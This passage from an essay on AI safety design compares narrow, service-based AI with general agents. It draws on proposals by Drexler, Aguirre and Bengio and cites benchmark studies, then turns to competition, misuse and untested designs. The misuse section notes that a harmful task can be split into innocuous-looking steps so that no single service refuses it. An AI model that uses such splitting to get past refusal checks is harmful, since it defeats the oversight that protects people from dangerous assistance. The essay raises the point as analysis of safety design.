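OpenEvidence is a language model that accepts any question, so its success is evidence for adapting such a model to one profession, not for building a narrow system. Specialised training alone often isn't enough to outperform general models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than general ones, partly because developers had built them on outdated general models. Leading general models also beat science-specialised ones in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which warns that differences in size and training could explain the gap.

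A model called Jev is closer to a narrow system, because it chooses among set answers instead of writing text. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) found that its performance depended on the task. On one set of mathematics problems, it ranked below all 19 general models tested, including small ones.

General models can also perform better in specialised settings. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models in settings built for one kind of task and in a general setting. Most did 10% to 30% worse in the general setting, so an agent that succeeded at 50% of tasks in a specialised setting might succeed at 35% to 45% in the general one.

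Better general models are therefore a serious objection to building every system from scratch for one job, though AlphaFold shows that a system built this way can work very well. They are a weaker objection to Drexler's proposal, because a company can use a general model to provide a single service. But safety then depends on limits around the model, such as a fixed list of outputs.

### Competition and misuse

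A company might build a general agent even if narrow services worked just as well. According to Aguirre, companies hope to capture a large part of the world's roughly $100 trillion yearly economic output by automating people's work. Governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage.

Drexler expects competition to put less pressure on people to hand over important decisions. He expects people to let AI act directly in missile defence and financial trading, which reward speed. But strategy usually allows more time, he argues, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people a choice of excellent options. This argument is persuasive for a general planning a war or a board planning a merger, but less so for the many ordinary decisions in between, where the main attraction of an agent is that nobody has to supervise it. Developers have put enormous effort into general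 agents since 2019.

Aguirre proposes changing the incentives through liability and caps on computation. These would make narrow and passive systems cheaper to offer, but governments would have to act against powerful companies. To prevent superintelligence, China and the United States would also have to agree on limits and verify them. Aguirre says the missing ingredient is political and social will.

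People can also misuse narrow tools, as the drug-discovery model that proposed poisons showed. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. Even Tool AI, the controllable kind of AI, is only "probably, in principle" manageable, according to Aguirre. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon.

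Dividing work among services could make some misuse harder to notice. The Singapore Consensus points out that people can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. A service that receives only one step has little basis for refusing it, while a general agent might receive the whole plan. A company that runs a chain of services therefore needs a check that covers all of a customer's requests, and that check has to understand much more than any single service does.

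### What an untried design can establish

Nobody has tried any of these proposals at scale, though many of the parts exist, including protein predictors, translation services and sandboxes. The Scientist AI is further from use. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers have tried its methods for generating theories only on specific subjects, with networks much smaller than leading models.

The proposals show that doing a wide range of tasks doesn't logically require a single general agent. They also identify choices a developer can make separately, such as what information a system has, what it can act on and who decides what it does next. They can't show how often a large collection of services would fail, or how much speed and quality people would lose by using such a collection instead of a single general agent.

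A company could begin to test this by running the same drug search with a chain of narrow systems and with a general system, on the same budget, and comparing the useful molecules, mistakes and unauthorised actions. A good result for the chain would be strong evidence about drug searches but weaker evidence about work that is harder to divide into steps. It would not show whether governments would enforce Aguirre's limits.
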